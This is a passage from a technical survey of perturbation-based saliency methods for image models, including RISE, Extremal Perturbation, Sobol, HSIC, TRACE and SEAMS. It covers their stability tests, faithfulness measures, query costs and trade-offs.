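The average squared error over these three cases is 0.06 for the first model and 0.007 for the second. The map describes the second model much better because the first depends more heavily on A and B appearing together. On a real RISE map, the user should average the values over cells before adding them up. Infidelity also depends on which perturbations the user tries, and it is not meaningful for Extremal Perturbation's summed masks, because their values are only counts of masks.

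No single measure is enough to test a map. In Cooper and colleagues' results for VOC, a gradient-based method called excitation backpropagation has the best deletion score (0.34) but one of the worst insertion scores (0.62). Sarpong and Commey cite research by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored best on one measure often came last on another, and they recommend using several different measures and reporting where the results disagree.

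### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this in 2018. The user replaces the weights with random values, usually one layer after another from the output back to the input, and makes a new map at each stage. In a companion test, the user trains the network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation produces crisp, attractive maps, but it failed the first test because those maps hardly depended on the weights and so couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned.

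Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on Extremal Perturbation, using VGG16 and the hybrid objective. They randomised the layers from last to first, and the masks changed markedly. They show this only in example pictures and give no similarity scores, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. Sarpong and Commey's table of published evidence has no entry for RISE on this test, because the original RISE paper reports perturbation scores instead.

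RISE should easily pass the weight-randomisation test, because its only information about the picture is the model's scores, and a randomised network's scores no longer follow the object. But passing is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a program that drew a new random blob for every set of weights would also pass. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient.

Anyone who runs the test on RISE should use the same colour scale for both maps, because a randomised network may produce a nearly flat map, and rescaling it would spread its noise across the full range of colours. The two maps should also use different masks so that they don't share noise.

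### A procedure for a new model

The test below checks stability first, because scoring a map's accuracy is of little use if the map changes with the random seed. It uses about 20 pictures and the settings the user intends to keep.

1. Split the RISE masks into two halves and make a map from each. This needs no new queries. If the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the halves is r, two full maps with different seeds should have a correlation of about 2r / (1 + r), so 0.80 between halves means about 0.89 between full maps. For Extremal Perturbation, try two or three other starting masks instead, which requires a change to TorchRay's code.
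2. Change one setting at a time, by a little and then by a lot. The table suggests values.

| Method | Setting | Reference | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Cells per side | 7 | 6, 8 | 4, 12 |
| RISE | Keep probability | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| RISE | Fill | average colour | none | blur, local mean |
| Extremal Perturbation | Greatest blur | 20 pixels | 18, 22 | 10, 40 |
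| Extremal Perturbation | Kernel width | 21 pixels | 14, 28 | none |
| Extremal Perturbation | Iterations | 800 | 700, 900 | 400, 1,600 |

3. When changing the iterations, adjust the growth of TorchRay's area penalty so that it ends at the same weight. For 1,600 iterations, the factor per iteration should be 1.00175 instead of 1.0035.
4. Compare each new map with the reference by rank correlation, by SSIM and by the overlap of their top 10% of pixels.
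5. Make the same comparisons between maps that ought to differ, such as maps for two classes in one picture, or maps from the trained network and a randomised one. If two seeds give an SSIM of 0.90 and two unrelated classes give 0.85, then 0.90 is poor.
6. Look at the results picture by picture, especially the worst few, before taking any average.
7. Compute insertion and deletion scores with at least two fills, and include a random ordering of the pixels for comparison.

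Step 4 needs several measures because each misleads in a different way. SSIM can overstate the similarity of maps that are mostly blank. Rank correlation can understate similarity because it counts the order of background pixels that don't matter. If two maps of 49 cells agree perfectly on the five most important cells but order the other 44 at random, their expected rank correlation is only 0.28. Smoothing can also make maps misleadingly similar. Bansal and colleagues found that averaging away the noise in ResNet-50's gradient maps made them increasingly similar to those of the robust ResNet-50, a different network.

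Each method needs 11 runs per picture, counting those in the table and one for the reference map. At the 2021 speeds, 20 pictures would take about an hour and a half with RISE and a little over three hours with Extremal Perturbation.

If RISE and Extremal Perturbation disagree on a picture, the cause may be their defaults, which differ in both the score being explained and the fill that replaces missing features. The maps measure different things until the user matches these choices. Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both methods explain the same output over the same features, then comparing their fills, and then measuring each method's error against a longer run.

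Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report such maps, covering the question, the method and the evidence. The first item is the model, the exact output and the input. The second is the definition of a feature and any processing of the values before display, such as smoothing, clipping or rescaling. The third is the reference that replaces missing features. For a RISE map, a caption could cover these items and the stability results in a few lines: ResNet50, softmax probability of the top class, 8,000 masks, 7 by 7 cells, p = 0.5, average-colour fill, debiased, colours from −0.1 to 0.4, correlation of 0.80 between halves, lowest rank correlation of 0.6 when the grid changes by one cell.

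## Methods that need fewer queries or fewer settings

RISE hides every part of a picture equally often, including the parts that have no effect on the score. Extremal Perturbation needs many passes through the model and a list of areas chosen in advance. Later methods need fewer passes or fewer chosen settings, but most of them lose an ability, such as detecting redundant features or running without gradients.

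### Splitting only the patches that matter

Hierarchical Perturbation, the method that Cooper and colleagues proposed as a faster alternative, returns to hiding one patch at a time. It begins with large patches and moves to smaller ones only where the large ones lowered the score. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 8 by 8 cells, each 28 pixels wide. The number of cells per side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side, rounded up.
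2. Slide a patch of 2 by 2 cells over the image, one cell at a time, which gives 49 overlapping positions. At each position, fill the patch with its own average colour and run the model.
3. If the score falls, add the fall to the map at every pixel under the patch. Ignore any rise.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map.
5. Halve the cell width and repeat steps 2 and 3, but only for patches that contain a pixel at or above the threshold.
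6. Stop when the cells would be narrower than 4 pixels or when no patch reaches the threshold.

Suppose the map has a value of 0.6 on a dog's head, 0.2 on its body and 0 on the grass. The threshold is the halfway point, 0.3, so the method divides the head into smaller patches and leaves the body as a coarse block. Cooper and colleagues chose the halfway point because a single high value raises it sharply, which quickly rules out most of an image with one small important region. For the same reason, a second object with less than half the effect of the first gets no finer detail.

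On this image, the three rounds can take at most 49, 225 and 961 queries, or 1,235 in total. The typical number is much lower. Cooper and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds per image on PASCAL VOC, which is enough time for about 320 queries at the speed RISE ran in the same test.

| Method, on VOC with ResNet50 | Seconds | Pointing game, all images | Pointing game, difficult images | Insertion | Deletion |
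|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Perturbation | 0.95 | 85.6% | 75.1% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| RISE | 23.61 | 88.9% | not reported | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.5 | 86.3% | 73.4% | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The new method's insertion score ties with Grad-CAM's for the best on VOC and is the best on COCO, at 0.68. Its deletion score is worse than RISE's on both datasets. Its lead over Extremal Perturbation on difficult images disappears if the comparison uses the 78.7% from Fong and colleagues' preprint. The new method is about 25 times as fast as RISE, and its maps are of roughly similar quality overall.

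The method loses the ability to detect redundancy. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it misses cases in which hiding two separate features together lowers the score by more than the sum of the falls from hiding each one alone. In the goldfish example, as with occlusion, the map stays at zero if no patch covers both fish. Every pixel then equals the threshold, so the method splits every patch and uses all 1,235 queries to produce a blank map. The method can still detect features that must be present together for a high score, because hiding any one of them lowers it.

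The method may also undervalue objects near the edge. Four patches cover each interior cell, but only two cover an edge cell and one covers a corner cell. Because the method adds up the falls in score from these patches, a small feature in the corner gets about a quarter of the value it would get in the middle, unless the program corrects for this.

The user no longer sets a number of masks, a keep probability or an area, and the method has no random element, so repeated runs give the same map. But Cooper and colleagues still had to choose the starting grid, the overlap, the halfway threshold, the smallest cell and the fill. The update formula printed in the paper appears to have the mask inverted, since it adds the fall outside the patch. The paper also gives the smallest patch as 4 pixels wide, but its stopping rule gives 14 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

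### Measuring how much each cell moves the score

RISE compares averages, and an average can hide an effect. Fel and colleagues proposed a different measure for image masks in 2021, based on Sobol indices, which engineers use to find out which inputs of a simulation cause its output to vary. The total Sobol index of a cell is the share of the score's variance that remains when every other cell is held fixed:

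total index of cell i = E[ Var(f | all other cells) ] / Var(f)

To estimate it, the user draws N masks, makes a copy of each with only cell i drawn again, and compares the scores:

total index ≈ (1 / 2N) · Σ ( f(mask) − f(mask with cell i redrawn) )² / Var(f)

The two four-cell models that RISE could not tell apart show the difference. Each cell is visible half the time, as before.

| Cell | Debiased RISE, both models | Sobol index, first model | Sobol index, second model |
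|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, B has an effect only when A is visible, and this shared effect counts toward both cells' indices. The indices therefore add up to 1.21 for the first model and 1.03 for the second, and the excess over 1 is the share of the variance that comes from A and B acting together. In the model whose score is 0.8 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0.2 otherwise, each cell has a total Sobol index of 1, although its debiased RISE value is zero.

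Cells that don't affect the score get a saliency of exactly zero, even with few masks. Redrawing such a cell leaves the score unchanged in every pair, so the chance effects of other cells, which make RISE maps noisy, cancel out.

The number of queries grows with the number of cells. The usual design runs two independent sets of N masks plus one altered copy of a set for each cell, or N × (cells + 2) queries. With N = 32, a 7 by 7 grid takes 1,632 queries and a 14 by 14 grid takes 6,336. The index is a squared quantity, so it can't show whether a cell raises or lowers the score. In the photograph of a dog and a cat, both animals could stand out on the map for "dog", even if the cat lowers the score.

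Novello and colleagues proposed HSIC attribution in 2022. HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of whether two quantities depend on each other in any way, including ways that leave the average unchanged. For each cell, it checks whether masks that treat the cell alike also tend to get similar scores:

HSIC of cell i ≈ trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

K is a table with a row and a column for each mask, containing 1 where two masks agree on cell i and 0 where they don't. L has the same layout, with values near 1 for pairs of masks with nearly equal scores. H subtracts the row and column averages. Every mask contributes to every cell, as in RISE, so a finer grid doesn't automatically require more queries.

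HSIC is closely related to RISE. If p is 0.5 and L contains the products of the scores, the exact HSIC value is proportional to the square of the debiased RISE value. The usual bell-shaped similarity also makes HSIC sensitive to the spread of the scores. For example, if the score is always 0.5 when a cell is visible and is 0.2 or 0.8 equally often when it is hidden, debiased RISE gives zero but HSIC does not. HSIC still gives zero when exactly one of two cells must be visible, because neither cell alone predicts the score. It also loses the sign of the effect and adds a setting, the width of the bell curve.

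A recent comparison found that HSIC had no general advantage in quality over RISE. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on ResNet-101 and on a version of that network from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For each network, it used three groups of ImageNet pictures and three measures, and RISE did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons. HSIC did better in the other two, both on pictures that the ordinary ResNet-101 classified correctly, with a higher insertion score (0.625 against 0.622) and a lower deletion score (0.227 against 0.248). The results don't include query counts for either method, so HSIC may still need fewer queries.

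### Using early scores to choose later masks

RISE draws all its masks without using the scores. TRACE, the main method in the paper by Gu and colleagues, draws them in rounds and uses the scores from each round to choose which regions to show in the next. It searches for a fixed number of regions that together keep the score as high as possible, rather than producing a graded map.

TRACE divides a picture into 64 superpixels and, for classification, looks for the best eight. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions from 64, and TRACE tries at most 160 of them:

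1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 masks that each show exactly eight regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Run the model on all 32 and keep the seven masks with the highest scores.
4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in those seven masks and lower the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, and return the best mask found in any of them.

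After the first round, a region that appears in six of the seven best masks has about ten times the weight of a region that appears in one, and about 100 times the weight of a region that appears in none. This narrows the search quickly, but chance affects the weights. A region with no influence on the score is absent from all seven masks about 39% of the time, and a region that raises the score only in combination with others can easily be absent too.

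Gu and colleagues estimate the benefit of adapting under assumed conditions. If one mask in 200 scores at least 80% as high as the best possible one, 160 purely random masks have a 55% chance of including such a mask. If adapting multiplies the odds of drawing one by 1.5 each round, the chance rises to 88%. The factor of 1.5 is assumed, not measured.

The selected regions depend heavily on how many the user asks for. On 100 photographs, the top six regions of an eight-region mask overlapped with a separately computed six-region mask by only 47% on average. Several different sets of regions may be almost equally good, or the search may often miss the best one. In either case, a region's absence from the mask isn't evidence that the model ignored it.

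TRACE can also supply the starting point for a full ranking. The standard procedure is a greedy search, which adds the region that improves the score most, then retests all the remaining ones. PhaseWin, an earlier method from the same group, avoids much of this retesting. CoPAIR, the paper's other new method, finds a starting point by merging the 64 regions into 16 larger groups and testing the groups singly and in pairs. The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs on ResNet-101.

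| Method | Queries | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | not listed | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 4,080 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 3,650 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 3,730 | 0.848 | 0.142 |
| PhaseWin | 1,750 | 0.804 | 0.148 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 1,520 | 0.821 | 0.158 |

The gap between RISE and the search methods is very large, partly because a greedy search directly optimises what the insertion test measures. Comparing starting points for the search is more informative. In a test on 100 photographs with a larger CLIP model, starting from TRACE raised the insertion score of greedy search from 0.839 to 0.872, while starting from random sets of regions lowered it to about 0.826. TRACE's starting point therefore adds information, though it slightly worsened the deletion score.

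Using fewer queries matters most for multimodal models, where each query is slow. Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with questions about whether an object is in a picture. When shown only the ten regions that TRACE selected, Qwen corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers and LLaVA corrected 288 of 300. TRACE needed about 165 queries and 16 to 22 seconds per case. At the same speed, 8,000 RISE masks would take about 13 minutes on Qwen and 18 on LLaVA. Greedy search corrected over 99% of the answers by trying every step of its ranking, but needed more than 4,000 queries.

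A corrected answer is weaker evidence about the cause of the error than it seems. TRACE searches for a mask that produces the right answer, so a success shows only that such a mask exists. When a model wrongly claims to see an object, hiding five sixths of the picture could change its answer from "yes" to "no" regardless of which regions stay visible. The repair test doesn't show how often this happens because it has no random masks as a control.

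### Random masks and segments for object detectors

Superpixels follow the edges of objects, but a superpixel that covers both a relevant and an irrelevant area gives them the same importance. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines superpixel masks with RISE's random grid masks for object detectors. A setting α fixes the share of RISE masks, and the rest hide randomly chosen superpixels. With 5,000 masks and α = 0.6, 3,000 would be random grids and 2,000 would hide superpixels. The method weights each mask by the same match between boxes that D-RISE uses.

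D-CRISP uses the same random masks for every picture, so it only has to generate new segment masks for each one. The detector still has to process every masked image, so D-CRISP saves time mainly compared with methods that use only segment masks, such as D-CLOSE and D-MFPP.

Andres and Del Ser tested the method on COCO with the YOLOv8 detector, using only detections with confidence above 0.7. They report significantly better faithfulness and localisation than random masking, with slightly more computation, and results comparable to or better than those of the segment methods. The D-RISE baseline used 5,000 masks, a 16 by 16 grid and p = 0.5. The method improves the maps more than it saves queries, and it adds three settings (α, the segmentation method and the number of superpixels) to the existing two, the number of masks and p.

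### Describing a region by its outline

Extremal Perturbation needs smoothing because 1,024 free numbers can describe a great many strange masks. *Extremal Contours* removes most of that freedom by describing the region as a closed curve around a movable centre. The radius of the curve in direction θ is

r(θ) = r0 + Re( Σ w_k e^(ikθ) ), summed over k = 1 to K

The first term gives a circle, and the others add waves around its edge. The program also keeps the radius positive. Two numbers set the centre, one sets r0, and two set each of the K waves, so the search adjusts 2K + 3 numbers, or 23 when K = 10. The result is always a single region without holes, and a straight line from the centre to any point on its edge stays inside it.

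A pixel at distance ρ from the centre gets a mask value near 1 inside the curve and near 0 outside it. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would hide the inside of the region. With the sign corrected, it is

m = 1 / (1 + exp( τ · (ρ − r(θ)) ))

where τ sets how sharp the edge is.

The search compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer, instead of class scores. Here e_o is the embedding of the original picture, e_p that of the picture with everything outside the curve blurred, and e_d that of the picture with the inside blurred. The search minimises

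−cos(e_p, e_o) + cos(e_d, e_o) + λ_a · area + λ_r · Σ k² |w_k|²

The first two terms resemble Extremal Perturbation's hybrid objective. The last term penalises high-frequency waves, which favours rounded shapes. The formula doesn't include a class, so a picture of a sheep and a cow gets one outline for the whole embedding, and the user can't ask for "sheep" and "cow" separately without changing the objective.

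The area weight λ_a changes automatically during the search. It equals 1 / (1 − cos(e_o, e_p)), up to a maximum of 5. At a similarity of 0.5 the weight is 2, and from 0.8 upwards it stays at 5. The search therefore focuses first on preserving the embedding, then more on shrinking the region as the similarity rises. To get a region of a given size, a user can instead penalise the difference between its area and a target.

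*Extremal Contours* compares the method with Extremal Perturbation on 100 pictures from each of two collections. The table shows the share of each map's total importance that falls inside the annotated object. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels.

| Network and pictures | Contour | Extremal Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.779 | 0.806 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.602 | 0.514 |
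| DINO, ImageNet | 0.814 | 0.758 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.652 | 0.538 |

The contour does better in three of the four rows, but this measure, like the pointing game, gives higher scores to maps that agree with people. A compact blob also has a built-in advantage when the objects are compact. On a separate faithfulness measure, based on how the prediction drops when highlighted regions are hidden, Extremal Perturbation did better on ResNet-50 (0.091 against 0.050) and worse on DINO (−0.052 against 0.045). All four values are close to zero, so neither method predicts the drops well.

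Searching over fewer numbers doesn't reduce the computation much. Each step runs the network forwards and backwards on two pictures, so a search of about 1,000 steps takes around 2,000 passes in each direction. The paper names two main free choices, the starting centre and λ_r. In its test picture, the search reached the same object from nine different starting centres. The user must also keep or change the defaults for the number of waves, the blur and the schedule for τ.

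The simple shape limits what one contour can cover. Covering two goldfish at opposite ends of a tank takes two contours, and the user must choose the number beforehand. The paper shows good results with two contours, but in its one example with four, the contours failed to cover the important objects. The paper states that the method captures long, thin objects poorly even with several contours.

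### Letting the search choose the area

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEAMS, which optimises one number per pixel and one more for the area, so the user doesn't have to choose a list of areas. On a 224×224 image it adjusts 50,177 numbers, a far larger search space than Extremal Perturbation's.

The program first makes all the pixel values positive, then scales them so that their average equals a budget α, and finally cuts off anything above 1. Pixels compete for this budget, since raising one lowers the rest. Most values end up near 0 or 1 without a separate penalty. The search minimises

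average of ‖ g(perturbed picture) − g(original) ‖² + 2α

where g is whatever output the user wants to preserve, such as a class probability or an embedding. Hidden pixels receive a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same picture, which the program twists, recolours and partly covers afresh at each step. It also crops, rotates and recolours the finished composite before running the model. A mask that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels should fail under these changes, which is how SEAMS discourages adversarial masks without requiring smooth ones.

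The factor of 2 in front of α sets the balance between competing goals, which is the kind of setting Extremal Perturbation was designed to eliminate. Trędowicz and colleagues use the same value for every network and output, but its effect depends on the output. A squared change in probability can't exceed 1, so a budget above one half is never worthwhile, but a squared change in an embedding has a different scale. For one transformer, the budget averaged 1.7% of the picture when the search preserved the class probability and 8.6% when it preserved the embedding. Some of that difference reflects how much of the picture each output needs, and some may come only from the difference in scale.

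The choice of fill affects the results here too. In a test on ten images, the class probability averaged 0.93 when blur replaced the hidden pixels and 0.68 when grey did. For a picture of a spaniel, it was 0.93 with blur and 0.34 with grey. The few visible pixels were enough for a high probability only together with the blurred background, and Trędowicz and colleagues say that readers should interpret the masks with this in mind.

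SEAMS needs gradients. With the main benchmark settings, it takes 6,000 forward and backward passes per image, which took 49.4 seconds on an RTX 3080. Extremal Perturbation took 40.4 seconds with the same number of passes. Trędowicz and colleagues compared the two on vision transformers by keeping the top 10% of pixels, filling in the others by interpolation with added noise, and recording the probability of the class.

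| Method | ViT-B/16, top 10% | DeiT-III-B/16, top 10% | ViT-B/16, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 45.1% | 67.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 23.7% | 26.2% | 47.7% |

This test favours scattered pixels, because interpolation can reconstruct much of what is missing between them when they are spread across the picture. In a control that Trędowicz and colleagues ran on a smaller transformer, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept 51.6% of the class probability, while a solid box in the centre kept 13.5%. SEAMS scored 58.8% on the same network, about seven points above the random scatter. Extremal Perturbation produces solid patches, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it found the right part of the picture.

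When the test instead removed the most important pixels first, the two methods were much closer. The average class probability on ViT-B/16 was 39.7% for SEAMS and 44.4% for Extremal Perturbation, where lower is better. iGOS++, which guides its mask search with gradients averaged along a path between two versions of the picture, did better than both, at 27.4%, and took 21.7 seconds. But iGOS++ isn't reliably better than RISE. In Gu and colleagues' test on ResNet-101, it scored 0.484 on insertion, where higher is better, and RISE scored 0.622.

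SEAMS can run much faster than it does at its benchmark settings. With 600 passes instead of 6,000, it took 4.9 seconds per image and kept 79.6% of the class probability at the 10% level, compared with 73.1% for the full search on the same 100 pictures. A longer search makes the mask smaller, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps. The full search scored higher, 68.3 against 64.9, on a test that uses most of the ranking by removing pixels from least to most important until only 10% remain. Stopping early therefore suits a user who needs only the most important 10% or 20% of pixels.

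Repeated runs of SEAMS give similar but not identical masks. Masks from different seeds on one network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the benchmark used the median of three masks to reduce the variation. Like other searches for a sufficient region, SEAMS often selects only one of several identical objects, such as one strawberry in a basket of strawberries.

### The trade-offs side by side

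The test conditions differ too much for a single ranking of the methods. Cooper and colleagues used ResNet50 and an RTX 2060, the SEAMS tests used mostly transformers and an RTX 3080, and *Extremal Contours* used only 100 pictures per collection. D-CRISP explains detected boxes instead of class scores. Gu and colleagues rank 64 superpixels, while the other classification tests rank individual pixels. None of these comparisons includes the Sobol method. In the table, "black-box" means the user needs only the model's scores, and the counts are for one map.

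| Method | Access | Runs of the model | Settings left to the user | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | black-box | 4,000 to 8,000 in the original paper | number of masks, grid, p, fill | noise; blurs small features |
| Extremal Perturbation | gradients | 800 forward and backward passes per area in TorchRay | areas, blur, kernel, iterations | may show only one of several sufficient regions |
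| Hierarchical Perturbation | black-box | at most 1,235 at 224 pixels | none required; fill and threshold can change | misses redundant features |
| Sobol indices | black-box | 1,632 for 49 cells and N = 32 | N, grid, fill | cost grows with the grid; no sign |
| HSIC | black-box | one per mask | number of masks, grid, similarity width, fill | no sign; misses some joint effects |
| TRACE mask | black-box | about 165 | number of regions, segmentation, rounds, fill | no graded map; result depends on the number of regions |
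| D-CRISP | black-box | one per mask | number of masks, p, α, segmentation | more settings than D-RISE |
| Extremal Contours | gradients and embeddings | about 2,000 forward and backward passes | starting centre, λ_r, number of contours, blur | poor fit for long or scattered objects |
| SEAMS | gradients | 600 to 6,000 forward and backward passes | area weight, steps, fill | mask may work only with its own fill |
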